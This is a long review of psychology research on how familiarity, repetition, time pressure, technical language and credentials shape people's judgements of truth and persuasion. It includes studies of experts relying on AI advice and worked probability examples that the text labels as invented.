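If people misread ease as a sign of truth, giving them another explanation for the ease should weaken the effect. Weisbuch and Mackie (2009), in *False fame, perceptual clarity, or persuasion?*, tested this with a familiar face rather than a familiar statement. They flashed a woman's photograph at students four times among pictures of other women, for 23 milliseconds each time, which was too brief for the students to notice. The students then read an essay in favour of higher taxes for motorway repairs, with her photograph beside it. Other students saw the photograph for the first time beside the essay.

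Before reading, some students rated how sharp the photograph was. Those who had unknowingly seen it before rated it as sharper, presumably because they found it easier to see. In the second experiment, another group rated how much they liked the woman instead. The table shows how strong the students found the arguments in the first experiment and how much they agreed with the essay in the second, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

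| Experiment and question before the essay | Photograph seen before | Photograph new | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 3.33 | 2.36 | +0.97 |
| 1: clarity of the photograph | 2.38 | 2.88 | −0.50 |
| 2: none | 3.77 | 2.36 | +1.41 |
| 2: liking for the woman | 4.11 | 2.75 | +1.36 |
| 2: clarity of the photograph | 3.75 | 4.46 | −0.71 |

In both experiments, the familiar face made the essay more persuasive unless students had rated the photograph's clarity. Weisbuch and Mackie concluded that students who had attributed the ease they felt to a clear photograph no longer attributed it to the essay. Asking students how much they liked the woman did not remove the familiar face's advantage. Familiarity made the essay more persuasive even though students did not like the familiar woman significantly more than the unfamiliar one (5.00 compared with 4.83).

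The first experiment fits this explanation quite well, because the clarity question lowered ratings among students who had seen the photograph before, from 3.33 to 2.38. In the second, it barely changed their agreement (3.75 compared with 3.77). The difference between students who had and had not seen the photograph disappeared because agreement among those who had not seen it rose from 2.36 to 4.46. The explanation, which depends on where people think the ease comes from, does not predict this rise. The groups were small, with 55 students across four conditions in the first experiment and 70 across six in the second, so both the rise and the interaction that supports the explanation may be due to chance.

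A third experiment, with 40 students, measured both how famous the woman seemed and how much the students agreed with her. Among students who had seen the photograph before, those who thought she was more famous agreed with her less (r = −.48). Among the others, the two ratings were unrelated. Weisbuch and Mackie propose that this is because each person attributes the ease to only one thing, either the woman's fame or the quality of her essay.

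They also cite their earlier finding that a familiar speaker is not especially persuasive when people remember having seen her before. Repeated statements seem to be different, since Sultan and colleagues' participants tended to believe headlines they remembered. Remembering a speaker's face explains why she looks familiar but gives no reason to believe what she says, whereas someone who remembers a headline may reasonably think that several news outlets reported it.

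### Familiar messages and careful reading

Familiarity may also change how carefully people read. In *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2001) proposed that when a message feels familiar, people take this as a sign that they already know enough to deal with it, so they stop examining it. They tested this by checking whether strong arguments still persuaded people more than weak ones when the message was familiar.

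In the first experiment, 120 students read a message opposing government controls on industry meant to reduce acid rain. Most had already heard it one, two or four times, when their only task was to rate features such as the pitch of the voice. Strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones if the message was new to them, but not if they had heard it even once. The evidence for this difference was weak, because the reported p value of .043 comes from a one-tailed test and a two-tailed test would give about .09. Rating the voice may also have encouraged students to pay less attention to the content later.

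The second experiment avoided that problem. Students carefully read a message about weight-loss centres while the acid-rain message played as background noise. They then read the acid-rain message and gave their opinion, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Students who had not heard it before agreed more with the strong version than with the weak one (4.51 compared with 3.57). Students who had heard it in the background agreed about equally with both (4.47 and 4.45), and this time the interaction was significant in a conventional test.

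Familiarity therefore helped the weak arguments but not the strong ones, so students seem to have distinguished less between them rather than become more inclined to agree in general. Overload is an unlikely cause, because students who had heard the background message still distinguished strong from weak arguments about weight loss. Mood is harder to rule out, because when students reported their mood before giving their opinion, those who had heard the message before were happier (5.51 compared with 4.51 on a nine-point scale). This may have made them read less carefully.

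Cacioppo and Petty (1989) had found the opposite. When students heard a message about compulsory final exams three times instead of once, they distinguished strong arguments from weak ones more clearly. Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing*, suspected that the studies' results differed because of their topics, since students care more about exams than about acid rain.

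In their first experiment, students heard the exam message either once or three times. Some believed that a faculty committee had prepared it for the university community, and others that high-school pupils had made it for a psychology experiment. Among students who thought the message mattered little, repetition removed the advantage of strong arguments, although this change fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = .06). Among those who thought it mattered more, repetition gave strong arguments an advantage, perhaps because it let students catch parts of the argument they had missed the first time.

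The second experiment, with 63 students, used background noise again. Exams would start either the following year or, for students with little at stake, ten years later. Repetition significantly reduced the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones among students with little at stake, but made no significant difference to the others. In the group with little at stake, students who found weak arguments more familiar also accepted them more, and familiarity statistically accounted for most of the effect of repetition. This analysis included only about 18 people, who rated familiarity after giving their opinions, so some may have found the arguments familiar because they agreed with them.

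Moons and colleagues' results complicate this account. In their first experiment, 39 students rated individual arguments for exams, some of which they had seen once before. When the exams would affect only a distant university, repetition raised agreement from 3.78 to 4.57 on a seven-point scale, by about the same amount for strong and weak arguments. These students still clearly preferred strong arguments, so repetition had not made them less discriminating. When the exams would affect their own university, repetition raised agreement with strong arguments from 4.32 to 5.17 but barely changed agreement with weak ones (3.34 to 3.20), which doubled the gap between them.

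Differences in procedure may explain why less involved students behaved differently between the two studies. Moons and colleagues asked students to rate each argument, which probably made even uninterested students consider the arguments one by one. Garcia-Marques and Mackie asked for an opinion on the issue after a whole message, so students could skim it.

If familiarity reduces scrutiny, it could also increase the influence of other cues. A patient who has heard a sales message before might examine it less and rely more on how confident the pharmacist sounds. None of these experiments varied such a cue independently of familiarity, so this remains a prediction.

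### When ease is a valid sign of truth

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) defend using ease of processing as a cue to truth. They draw on Bayes' theorem and the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. They argue that repetition makes statements easier to process, so if most of the statements people encounter are true, ease is more often a sign of truth than of falsehood.

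An invented example shows how this works and where it can fail. Suppose a person has heard half of the statements that she now has to judge. She finds 90% of those easy to process, and 30% of the new ones. Within each group, ease has nothing to do with truth. The probability that an easy statement is true is then

P(true | easy) = (0.5 × 0.9 × share of heard statements that are true + 0.5 × 0.3 × share of new statements that are true) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3)

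The calculation for statements that do not feel easy is the same, with 0.1 and 0.7 in place of 0.9 and 0.3.

| True among statements heard before | True among new statements | Chance that an easy statement is true | Chance that a less easy statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 72.5% | 53.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 50% | 42.5% | 48.8% |
| 80% | 90% | 82.5% | 88.8% |

The top row supports Reber and Unkelbach's argument, but the bottom row shows that the argument also requires the statements a person has heard to be true more often than the ones she hasn't. In that row, most of what she has heard is true, but the new statements are even more reliable, perhaps because they come from an encyclopedia. A statement that feels easy to process is therefore slightly more likely to be false than one that doesn't.

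The second row describes a typical laboratory experiment on illusory truth, in which researchers repeat true and false statements equally often. Ease has no validity as a cue in such an experiment, but participants may have learned to rely on it in settings where it works. The experiments therefore show that ease affects judgement, but they do not show that people are unreasonable to use it in ordinary life.

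A claim also becomes easier to process in much the same way whether a person hears it from many sources or many times from one. Suppose that each independent source supporting a claim doubles the odds that it is true. A claim that starts at 50% should then rise to 89% (odds of eight to one) with support from three independent sources, but only to 67% (two to one) after three showings of the same advertisement, because the later showings add no evidence. If both make the claim feel equally easy to process, a person who relies on that feeling will trust the advertisement too much or the independent sources too little.

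People can learn to interpret ease of processing differently. In a 2007 study, *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach trained participants on statements that tended to be false when they were easy to process. Afterwards, participants were more likely to judge easily processed statements false. They had been given the correct answers during training, whereas a person who sees a medicine advertised every evening seldom finds out whether the claims are true.

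## Judging under time pressure

Time pressure could make people worse at telling true claims from false ones, make them rely more on cues such as repetition, or both. Researchers have tested this by setting deadlines ranging from less than a second to ten seconds. They have mostly studied recognition, repetition, political agreement and AI advice as cues, rather than likeability or confidence.

### Cues that gained weight

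Kruglanski and Freund (1983) found that time pressure strengthened the influence of first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and starting numbers on people's judgements. In one experiment, trainee teachers in Israel marked a school essay that carried the name of either an Ashkenazi or a Sephardi pupil. The name affected their marks more when they were short of time. The essay was otherwise identical, so the experiment tested how much weight the teachers gave to the name. But an essay has no correct mark, so the result does not show whether hurried people would believe a false claim.

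Hilbig and colleagues (2012) studied how people compare two things, such as the populations of two cities, when they recognise only one of them. A simple rule is to choose the one they recognise. People followed this rule more often when they had two seconds to answer than when they had no limit, and they relied less on anything else they knew. With more time, someone might remember that the city they recognise is known for its small population, and choose the other.

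Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) found that a deadline made people more likely to judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable instead of whether it followed from the premises.

The best evidence of a rise for repeated statements comes from an experiment without a deadline. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) had 113 students listen to trivia statements and then rate the truth of 20 statements, half of them repeated. They asked some students for their first intuition and others for careful, accurate ratings. Half of each group also had to keep a string of letters in mind while rating. The table shows the percentage of statements that students rated as true.

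| Instructions and memory task | Repeated | New | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, nothing to remember | 70.8% | 46.1% | 24.7 |
| Careful, letters to remember | 80.5% | 40.9% | 39.6 |
| Intuitive, nothing to remember | 85.0% | 45.7% | 39.3 |
| Intuitive, letters to remember | 75.8% | 42.3% | 33.5 |

Repetition had the least effect on students who had a reason to be careful and no memory task. It raised their ratings by 1.03 points on the seven-point scale, compared with about 1.4 points for students who had a memory task and no reason to be careful. The effect in the first group was significantly smaller than in the other three (p = .02), but even this group believed repeated statements much more than new ones. Among students who answered intuitively, the memory task did not increase the effect of repetition and, if anything, reduced it.

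In a second experiment with 62 students, Garcia-Marques and colleagues changed the print colour of new statements to make some easier to read than others. Students who were careful and had nothing to remember rated the easier statements as slightly less true than the harder ones, perhaps because they noticed the colour and overcorrected for it.

Response times in this experiment show why a memory task is a poor substitute for a deadline. Students who answered intuitively took about 5.1 seconds per statement when they had nothing to remember and 8.9 seconds when they had letters to remember. They apparently used the extra time to make up for the burden on their memory, and a deadline would have prevented that.

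### Repeated statements with a second to answer

Researchers at the University of Mannheim expected time pressure to make people rely more on repetition when judging whether statements are true, and tested this in three experiments published in 2021. Participants first saw or heard trivia statements and sorted them by topic, or guessed whether a man or a woman had written them. After a five-minute break, they judged whether repeated and new statements were true, either against a deadline or with as much time as they liked.

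| Experiment | People | Deadline | Repeated called true | New called true | Did the deadline change the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.65 seconds | 61% | 51% | No (p = .84) |
| 2 | 149 | 1 second | 57% | 52% | No (p = .49) |
| 3 | 98 | Set for each person, 0.78 seconds on average | 59% | 48% | No (p = .17) |

The first experiment had two weaknesses. Every statement stayed on the screen for three seconds before the clock started, so fast readers could have made up their minds by then. The statements, such as the claim that a wombat takes 14 days to digest a meal, were also so obscure that participants who weren't rushed had no relevant knowledge to use. Participants judged 61% of the false statements to be true, compared with 52% of the true ones.

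The second experiment therefore used recordings, so that everyone received each statement at the same speed. Half of the statements were easy, each of which more than 80% of people had classified correctly in a pretest. The deadline did not increase the effect of repetition on the easy statements, although it should have if people can use their knowledge to overrule a feeling of familiarity only when they have time. The deadline also did not make people worse at telling true statements from false ones, although they called slightly more statements true overall (56%, compared with 52% without a deadline).

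In the third experiment, the researchers reworded the repeated statements so that participants could not recognise them from the first few words. They also added statements that contradicted earlier ones, so people had to listen to the end. Each person in the hurried group had to answer faster than they had in 80% of their own unhurried trials. Repetition again increased belief by about the same amount with and without the deadline, and people were again equally able to tell true statements from false ones.

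A non-significant result does not by itself show that an effect is absent, so the researchers also compared how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The combined data from the three experiments were about 16 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it increased the effect of repetition. That ratio depends on how large an increase the researchers assumed beforehand, but it still favoured no effect when they varied that assumption. The average effect of repetition was slightly smaller with a deadline (0.45 standard deviations) than without one (0.54), the opposite of what they had predicted.

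They concluded that the results fit the referential theory, in which repetition and knowledge work through the same quick associations in memory. On this view, people who know that a statement is false can recognise it as false without a slow search of memory. This explains why even a one-second deadline did not harm their judgements, though the result applies only to isolated facts that people had already heard in full.

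### News headlines

Time limits reduce accuracy more when people judge news, which takes longer to read. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment with American headlines, a six-second limit reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%, or about one extra mistake in 32 headlines. The limit was fairly mild, since people in a pilot study had typically taken 6.9 seconds. It still made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but it did not credibly change their overall tendency to answer "true" or "false".

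The time limit did not strengthen the effect of either cue in this experiment. People were more likely to call a headline true if it suited their politics, and the limit left this tendency unchanged. Their tendency to believe familiar headlines became slightly weaker. Sultan and colleagues suggest that time pressure may have interfered with the feeling of ease, or that people had not read enough of the headline to recognise it. They cite Pachur and Hertwig's finding against the second explanation: people recognise a city's name very quickly and rely on recognition more under time pressure. But headlines are longer than city names, so this finding may not apply to them.

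Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. People judged each headline within six seconds, then had unlimited time to say whether it was familiar. Some may have recognised a headline only after judging it. That headline would count as familiar even though familiarity had not influenced the judgement, which would make familiarity look like a weaker cue than it was.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, had people judge each headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of five dots. The second time, they had no time limit and nothing to remember. A comparison group judged each headline once, without restrictions.

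When people had more time, they believed fewer false headlines and about the same number of true ones. This held for political headlines in the main experiment (about 1,000 people) and for neutral headlines in an earlier test (623 people). Agreement with a headline's politics influenced hurried and unhurried answers equally (p = .96), which counts against the theory that people use thinking time mainly to defend their own side.

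Compared with the separate, unrestricted group, however, people who answered in haste were less willing to believe true headlines that went against their politics. Haste had no such effect on belief in true headlines that suited their politics. Political agreement therefore had somewhat more influence on judgements of true headlines under pressure. Bago and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the evidence was modest (p = .035), so the result is a hint at most.

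If haste raises belief in false headlines but not in true ones, it changes response bias as well as discrimination. In an invented example, unhurried people accept 70% of true headlines and 27% of false ones, while hurried people accept 70% and 35%. Haste then lowers discrimination (d′) from 1.14 to 0.91 and shifts bias (c) from 0.04 to −0.07, which means that hurried people are also slightly more inclined to say "true". Sultan and colleagues found only the loss of discrimination. The memory task or the choice of headlines may account for the difference.

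*Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* (2022) later used the same two-answer method. Its results generally supported the idea that thinking reduces belief in new conspiracy theories, but not among people moderately inclined to believe in conspiracies.

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, tested the effect of time pressure outside the laboratory. For two weeks, 110 students received three news items a day on their phones, soon after a German or British broadcaster published them. The students saw the original text, a paraphrase, or a version into which an AI model had inserted false information. Sometimes the item disappeared after seven seconds, but the students always had unlimited time to judge it.

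On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated true news about 1.09 points more accurate than false news when they had no time limit, and about 0.82 points more accurate when the text disappeared after seven seconds. The gap shrank by a quarter because students rated false news as more accurate under the limit, while their ratings of true news barely changed. However, students without a limit could still see the text while answering the questions, so the limit made students rely on memory as well as reducing their reading time. Students under the limit were also more likely to click through to the original story after learning that an item was false, perhaps because they wanted to finish reading it.

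Students also gave higher ratings to news they thought they had heard before. Shevchenko and colleagues do not report whether the time limit changed this effect. Their study therefore shows that haste can make people worse at telling true news from false in daily life, but not whether it makes them rely more on cues such as familiarity.

### Advice from AI systems

An AI system's answer can also serve as a cue, and a hurried expert may be tempted to accept it. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended more on automated aids under time pressure, but Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they depended on them less. When Rastogi and colleagues (2022) had people predict students' performance with help from an AI system, those with less time found it harder to move away from its suggestions.

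Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in front of them. For half of the images in each round, they had ten seconds. The researchers measured reliance on the AI system as

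reliance = |final estimate − first estimate| / (|final estimate − AI's estimate| + |final estimate − first estimate|)

Reliance is 0 if an expert keeps her original estimate and 1 if she adopts the AI's. The time limit raised average reliance by a small but statistically significant amount, from .48 to .54 (p = .017). If an expert's first estimate was 30% and the AI system's estimate was 50%, these averages would correspond to final estimates of 39.6% without the time limit and 40.8% with it.

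The time limit did not make harmful mistakes more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often experts moved from the correct to the wrong side of a clinically important 25% threshold after the AI system gave a wrong answer. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) with the limit and the same number without it. In these cases, the final estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4). The researchers interpret this as more severe bias, but they did not test the difference, and with only 19 cases in each condition it could easily be due to chance.

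Part of the rise in reliance may come from how it was measured. An expert who ignored the AI system and looked at the image again after two weeks would probably give a slightly different answer, and the formula would count that change as reliance. If haste made her estimates less consistent, measured reliance would rise even if the AI system influenced her no more than before.

Greater reliance can also be sensible. Without the AI system, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under time pressure. Someone who combines two independent, unbiased estimates should give the adviser's a weight of

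weight on advice = own error² / (own error² + adviser's error²)

If the AI system's typical error were 14 points, an invented figure, the best weight for its advice would be .48 without the time limit and .54 with it, which happen to be the values the researchers observed. The calculation is rough, because an AI system may make the same mistakes as the experts, but it shows that a hurried expert should rely more on an adviser whose accuracy has not changed. With the AI's help, the experts' average error was 11.7 points without the limit and 12.2 with it.

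The same reasoning applies to judging whether claims are true or false. If a cue multiplies the odds that a claim is true by R, an ideal judge should shift her threshold by ln(R)/d′, so the shift should grow as discrimination falls. In the invented pharmacy example, a confident tone moved the patient's threshold by 0.47 when she was unhurried and by 0.90 in the case where haste raised cue weight. An ideal judge who thought the tone multiplied the odds by 1.67 would have shifted hers by 0.47 and 0.88, respectively. Giving a cue more weight under time pressure is therefore a mistake only if the increase exceeds what the cue's validity justifies.

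### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most obviously in what people ran out of time to do.

| Experiment | What the deadline cut short | Ability to judge the content | Weight of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbig and colleagues | Recalling facts about two named things | Less use of other knowledge | Recognition gained weight |
| Mannheim experiments | Choosing an answer after reading or hearing the statement | Unchanged | Repetition unchanged |
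| Sultan and colleagues | Reading a headline and choosing an answer | Lower | Familiarity slightly weaker, political agreement unchanged |
| Bago and colleagues | The same, with a memory task | Lower | Political agreement unchanged in the main comparison |
| Shevchenko and colleagues | Reading a short news item | Lower | Not tested |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Examining a tissue image | Lower without AI advice | AI advice gained a little weight |

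Discrimination fell when people had too little time to take in the material, but held up when the time limit began after they had read or heard it. Under time pressure, people gave a cue more weight in two cases where the cue was quick to grasp and everything else was slow to examine. For example, an expert can read "50%" at a glance but cannot count the cells in a tissue image in ten seconds.

Cues take time to read too. A simple model treats cue weight as a product:

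cue weight = full effect of the cue × chance of taking it in × (1 − chance that the content overrides it)

Time pressure can make people less likely to examine the content of a message and less likely to take in cues such as likeability, confidence or familiar phrasing. If it mainly stops them from examining the content, the cue has more influence on their judgement. If it also stops them from taking in the cue, the two effects can cancel out. The figures in this table are invented.

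| Situation | Chance of taking in the cue | Chance that the content overrides it | Cue weight, as a share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Deadline, cue obvious at a glance | 95% | 20% | 76% |
| Deadline, cue takes time to read | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Deadline starts after reading and recall | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The second row resembles Hilbig and colleagues' experiment, the third a familiar headline, and the last the Mannheim experiments. Political agreement fits less well. People have to read at least part of a headline to know which side it favours, which may be why time pressure did not increase the effect of agreement, but neither team measured when readers noticed the slant.

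Betsch and Glöckner (2010) predict that hurried people will drop cues only if they have to search for them. They argue that if all the cues are in plain view, people can combine them quickly, so a deadline should not change how much each one counts.

As the heuristic-systematic model predicts, time pressure also doesn't make people rely more on a cue that they would not have overridden with more time. People with unlimited time had no better evidence about the wombat's digestion than people with 0.65 seconds. Motivation matters for the same reason. In Garcia-Marques and colleagues' experiment, instructions to judge carefully reduced the effect of repetition only when students also had nothing to remember, so taking time away from someone who was not going to think hard should make little difference.

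Experimental countdowns differ from ordinary time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressed because they have many cases, not because each one has a timer. People with many claims to judge can spend longer on the important ones or put off a decision, but the participants in these experiments could not. Ordinary time pressure may therefore do less harm than a fixed deadline when people recognise which claims matter, and more when they see no reason to stop because a claim is confident or familiar.

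### Likeability and confidence against the clock

No published experiment seems to vary a speaker's likeability or confidence together with a deadline and measure whether people believe true and false claims. Kruglanski and Freund's essay experiment comes fairly close because it varied the supposed writer's ethnicity, but ethnic stereotypes are a different cue from likeability or confidence. Tenney and colleagues' work on confident informants used a second task rather than a deadline.

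The other results give some reason to think that a confident voice could carry more weight under a deadline, because a listener hears it along with the claim and needs no extra time to notice it. This would apply only if she knows enough to correct for the speaker's confidence when she has more time. A doctor listening to a pharmacist therefore has more to lose from haste than a patient who knows little pharmacology, because haste could stop the doctor from remembering a drug interaction.

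Time pressure may reduce the measured effect of written confidence. A reader who skims can miss the word "probably" and take an uncertain answer as more certain than it was. Hurried readers would then respond to sure and unsure answers in much the same way, but they might believe more wrong answers. The effect of time pressure on likeability's influence is harder to predict, because it may depend on how long likeability takes to notice. People can notice a smile in a moment, but the students in Chaiken's experiments had to read part of an interview to find out whether the administrator was pleasant.

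A good test would use recorded claims, half of them true, each in a confident and a hesitant version. The countdown would start when the claim began for some listeners and when it ended for others, which would separate the time needed to take in the message from the time needed to think about it. Listeners would also report afterwards how sure each speaker had sounded, so that researchers could distinguish cues that listeners ignored from cues they never noticed. The experiment would need to be large, because even with 760 people and 32 headlines each, Sultan and colleagues could estimate the change in the effect of familiarity only to within about 0.12 standard deviations. If a small study found no change, that would be weak evidence that there was none.

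## Judging complex material

A text can be difficult because of its wording, subject matter or length. A medicine leaflet that uses "hepatotoxic" instead of "harmful to the liver" has hard wording, which a rewrite would fix. When a leaflet explains in plain words that two drugs compete for the same liver enzyme, the patient can follow the explanation but doesn't know enough to tell whether it is true. She will probably stop reading a forty-page leaflet before she reaches the sentence that matters to her, even if nothing in it is hard.

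To check a claim against the content, a reader has to reach the relevant passage, understand it and know enough to judge it. Suppose a patient and a doctor each have a 90% chance of reaching the passage and, because of its wording, a 50% chance of understanding it. If they understand it, the patient has a 20% chance of knowing enough to judge it and the doctor a 90% chance. Multiplying the three chances gives the patient a 9% chance of checking the claim and the doctor a 41% chance. If plain wording raises the chance of understanding to 90%, the patient's chance of checking the claim rises to only 16%, while the doctor's rises to 73%.

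Complex wording can weaken a good argument. *The relation between syntactic complexity and advertising persuasiveness* reports an experiment in which strong advertising claims were less persuasive in complex sentences because readers thought of fewer reasons to support them. This does not show that readers rely more on cues such as likeability or confidence when material is difficult. To test that, researchers have to vary a cue as well as sentence complexity.

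### Technical testimony and credentials

Jurors usually want to reach the right verdict but may be unable to follow the scientists who testify. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 people from the Princeton, New Jersey, area a one-hour video of an invented trial. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist for the company.

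For some jurors, the biochemist had degrees from prestigious universities, worked at a similar one and had published 45 articles on cancer. For others, his degrees came from obscure institutions, he worked at a large state university and had published far less. He testified in either plain or technical language, saying "liver disease" in one version and "hepatomegaly" in the other. The company's expert always had impressive credentials and used technical language. Jurors gave their verdicts without discussing the case.

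| Biochemist's language and credentials | Jurors | Voted for the worker | Confidence in the worker's case (−9 to 9) | Estimated probability that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, high credentials | 12 | 91% | 6.45 | 96% |
| Technical, moderate credentials | 16 | 64% | 1.28 | 49% |
| Plain, high credentials | 14 | 64% | 1.86 | 53% |
| Plain, moderate credentials | 12 | 83% | 4.17 | 70% |

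When the biochemist used technical language, jurors' estimate of the likelihood that PCBs had caused the cancer was 47 percentage points higher if he had high credentials. When he used plain language, it was 17 points lower if he had high credentials, but this difference was not significant. The interaction between language and credentials was significant for all three measures, so the experiment supports the claim that people rely more on a cue when material is difficult.

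The evidence from the verdicts is weaker than Cooper and colleagues report. They give p = .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but with groups of 12 and 16 people it would be about .18. For the interaction, they report p < .01, but the same numbers give about .04. The interaction in the probability estimates was much stronger (p < .001). However, the jurors watched the video in 19 small groups, and people in the same room may have influenced one another even without talking.

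It is also unclear whether technical language influenced jurors by making the evidence too hard to follow. On average, they answered 7.27 of ten true-or-false questions about the trial correctly, and those who heard technical testimony did about as well as the others. They may have remembered the facts without being able to weigh them, but the test did not measure that.

The distinguished biochemist was also significantly more convincing in technical language than in plain language (96% compared with 53%). If technical language had merely hidden his arguments, it should have helped him only if they were weak. Cooper and colleagues suggest that jurors may expect a distinguished scientist to sound technical and react badly when he doesn't, or that credentials and impressive language are especially convincing together. They regard both explanations as speculative.

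The two versions differed slightly in content, although four graduate students in molecular biology judged them equivalent. In the passage printed in the paper, only the plain version says that PCBs caused liver disease in humans, and only the technical version names the publisher of the research, which could itself have acted as a cue.

Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, found that an inventor's expertise influenced people who understood little of a new product's description but had no effect on those who understood more. The researchers told participants that the inventor was either an expert or a novice. In one study, they varied how long people could see the description, and in another, how much background knowledge people had.

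In the study of viewing time, having less time made people rely more on the inventor's expertise, presumably because they could take in who the inventor was faster than they could understand the product. As in the trial, the results cannot show whether this reliance made people more accurate.

*The effects of language complexity in a counterattitudinal appeal to laypeople* (Obertynski, 1996) tested the effect with 167 students, who heard a speech on a legal issue arguing for a position they opposed. The speaker had high or low status and used simple or complex language. Obertynski also intended to compare strong and weak arguments, but that manipulation failed.

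Students who heard the simple speech seem to have examined it more closely. Their attitudes were related to both favourable and unfavourable thoughts about the issue, whereas the attitudes of students who heard the complex speech were related only to favourable thoughts. Her abstract describes several differences between men and women, but it does not describe status having a greater effect when the language was complex. A local controversy over a plea bargain may have given the students strong feelings about the issue, and those feelings could have mattered more to them than the speaker's status.

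Some writers seem to gain authority by being obscure. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber called this the *guru effect*, in which admirers who cannot understand a passage assume it must be profound. This would explain why technical language helped the distinguished biochemist. *Persuasion and Pragmatics* describes tests of a model of the guru effect in which a credible source changes people's attitudes by influencing how they interpret ambiguous material.

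### When difficulty counts against the writer

People often think less of writers whose wording is hard to follow. In 2006, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer published five experiments on needlessly complex writing. Most of the students he surveyed admitted using more complex words to seem intelligent, but when he replaced words in essays with longer ones, readers thought the writers less intelligent. A font that was hard to read had the same effect, which suggests that readers were responding to low processing fluency. When the difficulty had an obviously irrelevant cause, readers overcorrected and judged the writer more favourably. In 1987, Benson and Kessler had found that legalese made legal writing seem less persuasive and its author seem less likely to work for a prestigious firm.

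Ratneshwar and Chaiken saw the same reaction in a pilot study, in which people blamed the source for messages they could not understand. A reader who struggles with a text can decide either that it is badly written or that the subject is beyond them. Strong credentials may make a reader blame the subject, while long words in a student's essay make it easier to blame the writer. The trial results are consistent with this. Technical language raised the jurors' estimate by 43 points for the distinguished biochemist and lowered it by 20 for the other, although the drop was not significant.

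In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, readers rated authors as more credible when their scientific texts were easy than when they were difficult (4.33 compared with 3.49). This advantage appeared only when the text agreed with what the reader already believed, perhaps because plain wording made it easier for readers to see what they disagreed with.

Simplifying complex material can also lead readers to rely too much on their own judgement. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople real articles about science, written either for the public or for experts. People agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgement of them. Scharrer and colleagues worry that such readers underestimate how much they still depend on experts. For example, a patient who reads that a drug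 "relaxes the blood vessels" may feel able to decide for herself whether to combine it with another, although the explanation leaves out the information she needs to do so.

The popular articles may also have differed from the expert ones in ways other than difficulty, for example by leaving out doubts. Greater agreement is not necessarily a mistake, since it made readers more accurate if the claims were true. To test whether simple wording helps readers tell true claims from false ones or only makes them agree more, researchers would have to present both true and false claims in easy and difficult versions.

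People can feel that they understand something better just from hearing that someone else understands it. In the first study of *You Understand, So I Understand*, participants read scientific information and learned whether scientists understood it. With a low-quality source, participants rated their own understanding at 3.18 when scientists understood the information and 2.60 when scientists did not. The effect was weaker with a high-quality source. Source quality alone did not significantly affect how believable or trustworthy the information seemed. This is a reason not to assume that people always rely on a source's standing when a subject is hard.

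### Choosing between two experts

Plain wording is not much help when two experts disagree and the listener knows too little to judge either. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked whether a novice can have good reasons for believing one expert over another, and described five kinds of evidence that she might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives and how well they answer each other's objections
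- whether other experts agree
- what other experts think of the two experts' competence, including the qualifications they have awarded them
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past record of being right

A novice can rarely judge experts' arguments directly, because they depend on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can assess. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores several. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of who knows more, but warns that a practised debater or a well-coached witness may answer quickly and smoothly without being better informed. A novice who judges by smoothness is therefore still relying on confidence and fluency.

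Courts rely heavily on this kind of evidence, since lawyers question the other side's experts and call their own. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws in research. Judges and lawyers also evaluate the quality of expert evidence poorly, despite their legal training.

A novice can more easily count the experts who agree than judge their arguments, but the count may mislead her. The more independently a second expert thinks, the more that expert's agreement should strengthen her belief in the first.

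Suppose the novice thinks the first expert is 50% likely to be right. A colleague who examines the evidence for herself might agree with 80% of his right answers and 30% of his wrong ones. By the same calculation as for an adviser's confident tone, her agreement should raise the novice's estimate to 73%. A devoted student who repeats whatever the expert says agrees equally often whether the expert is right or wrong, so agreement from one such student, or from ten, should not change the estimate.

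Goldman concludes that a large number of supporters means little unless at least some of them would have objected to a mistake. A novice can sometimes judge this from who the supporters are. Support from a rival laboratory, or from a scientist who once held the opposite view, is more informative than support from an expert's own students. But the novice may not know that two apparently independent reviews rely on the same three studies.

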